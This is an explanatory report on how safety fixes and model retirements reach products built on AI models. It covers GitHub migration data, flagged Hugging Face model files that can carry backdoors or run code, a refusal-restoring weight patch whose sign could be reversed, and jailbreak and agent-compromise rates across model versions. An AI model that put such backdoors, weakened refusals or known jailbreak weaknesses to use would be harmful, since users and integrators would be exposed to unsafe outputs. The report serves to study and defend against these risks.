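Kim searched GitHub for commits that mentioned a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down. Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged that 62% were real moves away from the retired model. Many of the others just tidied up a list of models. Kim adjusted the main results for this error rate.

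An estimated 82% of the real migrations came after the shutdown date. The median delay was 39 days from the shutdown date and 158 days from the supplier's announcement. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

In the hand-checked sample, 40% of the late migrations repaired a product that had stopped working. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure, and 14% were clean-ups of model lists. Some projects were probably not in use, and some models may have kept working for a while after the official date. If the sample is typical, about a third of all real migrations (40% of the 82% that were late) repaired a product that had already broken.

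In about 8% of the real migrations, the program had hidden the failure from its users, for example by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, which a monitor that checked only whether the app replied would have missed.

Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. Experience didn't reduce the share of late migrations either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 to 22 days. Only 3% of migrations were in projects that already had a software layer for switching between models, and those projects were about as late as the rest.

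In 94% of the migrations, programmers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it, a practice called hard-coding. Only 6% could make the change in configuration or documentation files alone. Replacing a name is easy if it appears in one place, but 26% of migrations touched three or more files. The work also depended on what else the product contained:

| Type of product | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
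|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned products need the most work because the old fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. The figures are rough because Kim inferred the type of product from the changed code. In the hand-checked cases, the last three types had medians between 224 and 411 added lines, compared with 7 for prompt-only products. The gap between simple and complex products is therefore more reliable than the differences among the complex ones.

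Few projects showed any sign of testing the new model. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that programmers rerun after each change. About 11% of the commits added a line of code that checks or evaluates something. Some programmers surely tried the product by hand, but they might not notice that a new model has started to ignore part of the system prompt.

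### How much notice helps

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. In Kim's data, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. OpenAI gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% of those migrations were late.

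Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, a method that works with odds instead of percentages. Here the odds are the share of late migrations divided by the share on time. The regression gave a coefficient of −1.36 on the logarithm of the notice period. If a supplier multiplies its notice by *k*, the odds of a late migration are therefore multiplied by *k* to the power of −1.36. For a doubling:

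2^−1.36 ≈ 0.39

Starting from 89% late, the calculation is:

Odds before: 0.89 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 8.1

Odds after: 8.1 × 0.39 ≈ 3.2

Share late after: 3.2 ÷ (1 + 3.2) ≈ 76%

Doubling the notice again would bring the share down to about 55%. With about a year's notice, six times the original two months, the formula still gives about 41%. The share for the Assistants API was much lower, perhaps because moving away from it meant rewriting code, which encourages people to plan.

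The estimate is also less certain than one might expect from the number of commits. Kim's margin of error accounts for several commits coming from the same project, but not for everyone leaving a particular model having had the same notice. Only 13 retirements could be compared, and some don't fit the pattern. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for one preview model and 97% of migrations were late, whereas Anthropic gave 62 days for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79% were late. Longer notice probably helps, but the 0.39 is a rough estimate.

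A firm shutdown date may also affect when projects switch models. Google published an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash a year ahead, then moved the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Between 23 and 29 projects left the model each week, with no surge around either date. In the first week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their usual number.

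### Why a retirement is only a stand-in for a safety fix

An integrator eventually has to replace a retired model because its product will stop working, but it can put off switching to a safer model if the supplier leaves the old one running. Safety fixes would therefore probably spread more slowly than the migrations in Kim's data, unless the danger was serious or had been in the news. This is a guess, because none of those migrations was made for safety alone.

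The search also missed projects that switched models without naming the old one in the message, and projects that never switched. The second group matters more here, because an abandoned chatbot that still runs on an old model will not appear in any count of migrations.

Many open-source projects have no one whose job is to read a supplier's notices. Suppliers e-mail the notices to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor, and several programmers learned of a model's retirement from an error message. A carmaker is more likely to have a contract and a contact at the supplier, so it might start earlier than a volunteer. But it might still finish later, because it has more to test and has to file the update if the change requires new vehicle software in China. If the car sends its requests through the carmaker's own server, the carmaker can change the model there without updating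 any cars.

Some notices have to pass through another company before they reach the businesses using the model. Weiyu AI's *DeepSeek V4*, a documentation page from a Chinese customer service platform, tells customers who already use DeepSeek to replace the old model names in their settings. A shop with a chatbot on that platform might never read DeepSeek's own announcements, so it depends on Weiyu to relay them and on someone at the shop to update the settings.

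### Flaws in downloaded models

With open weights, a fix depends on the people who run the copies. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides some evidence on how they respond to public warnings. The researchers started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026, then looked for those models in public code, other models and working applications.

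| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), in 5,040 projects |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 derivatives of 136 flagged models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 applications that refer to a flagged model |

The most common type of flaw they describe involves the model's file. Some file formats can contain program code as well as the model's parameters, and that code runs when someone loads the model. An attacker could use it to steal passwords from the server, even if the model gives good answers. The database also covers hidden backdoors, which change a model's output in response to a certain input, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

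Flawed model files are mostly a different problem from a model that gives dangerous advice or sends the wrong command to a car. A scanner can look for suspicious code in a file, and saving the same parameters in a safer format can remove that danger without changing the model's answers. No comparable scanner detects every kind of bad behaviour, and correcting behaviour usually means changing the parameters, which can create new faults. The study therefore shows how far a flawed file can spread after a warning, but not how many products behave unsafely.

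It also doesn't show that 3,757 flagged models are in active use. A model's name can stay in code that nobody runs, and the most frequently mentioned model was made for automated tests. Many of the others are not chatbots. One widely used model, for example, classifies the sentiment of a text. It appears in 449 projects and 82 applications. People have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, and only four of those had moved to the safer file format.

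The warnings often don't follow a model when people reuse it. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 had their own flag. The others may be safe, or they may be unscanned, like most derivatives of the sentiment model. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models and found no checks of where a model had come from or whether its file was safe.

Ordinary software has better tools for delivering fixes, but they still don't solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the software packages used by 52 open-source language model projects. Half of the package updates they studied came within 11 days of the release of a safe version, much faster than Kim's migrations, but this figure doesn't account for projects that never updated. Only 17.3% of the projects had recorded any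 security-related package change, and 75.8% of those that listed their required packages still included a vulnerable version.

### Safety loss in fine-tuned models, and a patch

An integrator that installs the latest model can still weaken the model's safety by fine-tuning it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured this effect in models that other people had fine-tuned and published. They used 15 public tests to score each model from 0 to 100 on four qualities: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general ability.

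The eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version. That average includes the model before Meta's chat training, which naturally scored badly. Without that model, the average drop was about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged widely, and one derivative scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's version.

The average safety score of four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B hardly changed, but their score for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. An integrator that tested them only on harmful requests would have concluded that fine-tuning had done no damage.

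Han and Takahashi chose small, mostly well-documented models, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so the averages don't estimate the typical loss across Hugging Face.

Retraining every derivative would be expensive, so Han and Takahashi propose a patch that someone can add afterwards. It works in three steps:

1. Give the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts, and record the numbers inside the model just before it answers. The difference between the two averages is a "safety direction", *v*, which the researchers scale to length 1.
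2. For certain tables of parameters, *W*, calculate a small change: Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*).
3. Add that change to any fine-tuned model with the same original.

The part in brackets, *v*ᵀ*W*, measures how strongly the table already pushes the model in the safety direction. The number λ sets how much to add. In the main version of the patch, λ is 0.2 for the small models, which makes that push 20% stronger, and 0.4 for the larger models. Calculating the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. An integrator can remove the patch if it causes trouble.

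| Original model | Safety score of the original | Average of the derivatives | With the patch | Change in answering harmless requests | Change in the average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | −2.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | −1.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | −4.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | −7.6 | −0.4 |

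The patch worked best on the smallest Llama models, where it more than restored the lost safety. On the largest models, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless requests by 7.6. This looks much like the effect of a stricter system prompt, which mostly makes a model more cautious. These results are averages, and three of the eight small Llama derivatives had a lower overall score with the patch than without it.

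Differences of two or three points may not mean much, because three AI judges scored the responses by majority vote and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using only one judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi also drew the prompts for calculating and testing the direction from the same 15 collections, although no prompt appeared in both groups. They did not test attackers who adapt to the patch. Someone could also reverse the patch's sign to weaken a model's refusals.

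The idea is attractive because a developer could publish one patch for the whole model family without knowing who had fine-tuned its model. Someone running a derivative would still have to find the patch, install it and test the result. For many of the exposed model servers found on the internet, it isn't clear who would do this.

### What DeepSeek's later releases changed

An update is worthwhile only if the new version is better in ways that matter to the product, and sometimes the gain is large. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared older and newer models as coding agents, using the same combinations of task and agent software. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was compromised at least once in 310 combinations where its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, never was. The reverse happened in only five. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the figures were 227 and seven. The newer models were still far from safe, since both Qwen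 models were compromised in 388 combinations.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. Either change could be an improvement, but a product tuned to the old model's behavior might need a new prompt.

For DeepSeek, the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested several versions on the same requests. Lower scores are safer:

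| Model | Release | Harmful requests asked directly | Requests designed to get around refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| V3.1, reasoning before it answers | August 2025 | 26.7% | 25.0% |

The first column barely changed. The top and bottom rows differ by only about five answers out of 120 direct requests. The models became harder to manipulate, at least with these 96 requests. CAISI's evaluation of the same year, reported by TechRepublic, was less encouraging, since V3.1 complied almost as often as R1. The improvement apparently depended a good deal on the testers' methods.

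V3.2, from December 2025, did better on another test, *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026). Attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the model almost never gave a harmful answer to a direct request. But attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time on V3.2-Speciale, a variant DeepSeek released the same day. An integrator can't assume that two models with similar names and the same release date are equally safe.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed every known weakness, either. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* that V4-Pro refused all their direct harmful requests but still had a publicly known weakness from V3.2. DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August, but its change log does not mention the weakness.

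The log is generally not much help in deciding whether to update for safety. It has plenty of scores for coding and mathematics. It also records that R1-0528 made up fewer facts and that V3.1-Terminus mixed Chinese and English less often, a problem users had reported. It has no comparison of how often successive models refuse dangerous requests or follow instructions hidden in documents.

Products that called "deepseek-reasoner" got these versions automatically, while customers of other hosts had to choose whether to adopt them. The American hosting company Baseten shut off its shared R1-0528 service on 19 December 2025 and recommended V3.2, according to its *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*. Requests for the old model then returned an error, but customers could ask for a private deployment of the old weights. When Baseten retired V3.1 the following June, it recommended GLM 5.2,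 a model from another developer, according to its *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)*. Customers who switched to GLM 5.2 would not benefit from a fix in DeepSeek's next model.

No public record shows which version most of the carmakers, hospitals and district offices from the 2025 wave run now. Their announcements rarely named a version, and China's register doesn't track version updates. A hospital that bought a server with R1 installed in February 2025 could still be using the original weights.

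### Remedies and what they cost

Longer notice is the remedy with the most evidence. It requires the supplier to keep the old model running, which takes up expensive hardware. Kim argues that suppliers would lose little by giving more notice, because only 8% of migrations moved to another supplier. But the same figure means that suppliers lose few customers by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to change. Customers can sometimes persuade them. DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available after September 2026 in response to demand. When a model has a dangerous fault, long notice also keeps the faulty model in use for longer. A supplier could release the corrected version at once, let customers test it beside the old one, and set an early but firm end date for the old one.

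Suppliers could also send warnings to the product instead of someone's inbox. Kim suggests including a retirement warning in each API response and in the logs of the suppliers' programming tools. This takes little effort, but someone has to read the logs, and the dog-breed app shows how easily a program can hide a message from the people who need it. Projects could also run an automatic check that compares their model names with suppliers' retirement lists and blocks a new release if a retirement date is close. Kim believes this would have prevented most of the late migrations, which seems optimistic because such checks usually run when someone changes the code, and a neglected project may go months without a change.

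For ordinary software, security teams publish advisories that list the affected versions and the first fixed one. An advisory for the imagined lane-assist fault could also give the phrase that triggers it and recommend that carmakers block the command while the car is moving. Integrators could then protect their customers before they finish testing a new model. Publishing is risky because attackers also read advisories, and old copies of open-weights models stay vulnerable. Developers also have to be willing to disclose faults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave six of the nine companies, including DeepSeek, a D+ or lower for information sharing.

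An advisory is useful only to integrators that know what they are running. A component list would record the exact model version, the model it was derived from, the system prompt, the document collection and the filters. A carmaker's list would also have to record which software each vehicle has. Keeping the list accurate takes work, and it may be impossible for a hosted model if the supplier can change the version behind a name and doesn't report the version with each answer. Without a list, a carmaker could receive a clear warning and not know whether it applied. It would also find it harder to defend itself in a liability case about a missing update.

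Regression tests address the opposite danger, that a fix breaks something else. The integrator gives the old and new versions the same requests and examines the answers that differ. For the city portal described earlier, the 2,400 test answers could serve as the baseline. Rerunning the questions takes little work compared with having officials judge the changed answers. But that review is needed, because the total score stays the same if the new version corrects ten answers and gets ten others wrong. Testers may also want to ask the old model new follow-up questions, which is another reason for suppliers to keep both versions available for a time.

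The developer, in turn, needs to hear about faults that appear only in other companies' products. Many companies already accept reports of security flaws, but their forms may not suit a fault such as a model misunderstanding "switch it off". A useful reporting channel needs staff who can reproduce a fault, decide whether the model caused it, and warn other customers. That costs money, and many reports will be duplicates or problems with the integrator's own prompt. The integrator may also hesitate to send its prompt and documents, which can contain trade secrets or customers' data. It can often avoid sending them by cutting the example down to the words that cause the fault. If the fault disappears when the integrator removes its own prompt, the integrator can probably fix the problem without waiting for a new model.
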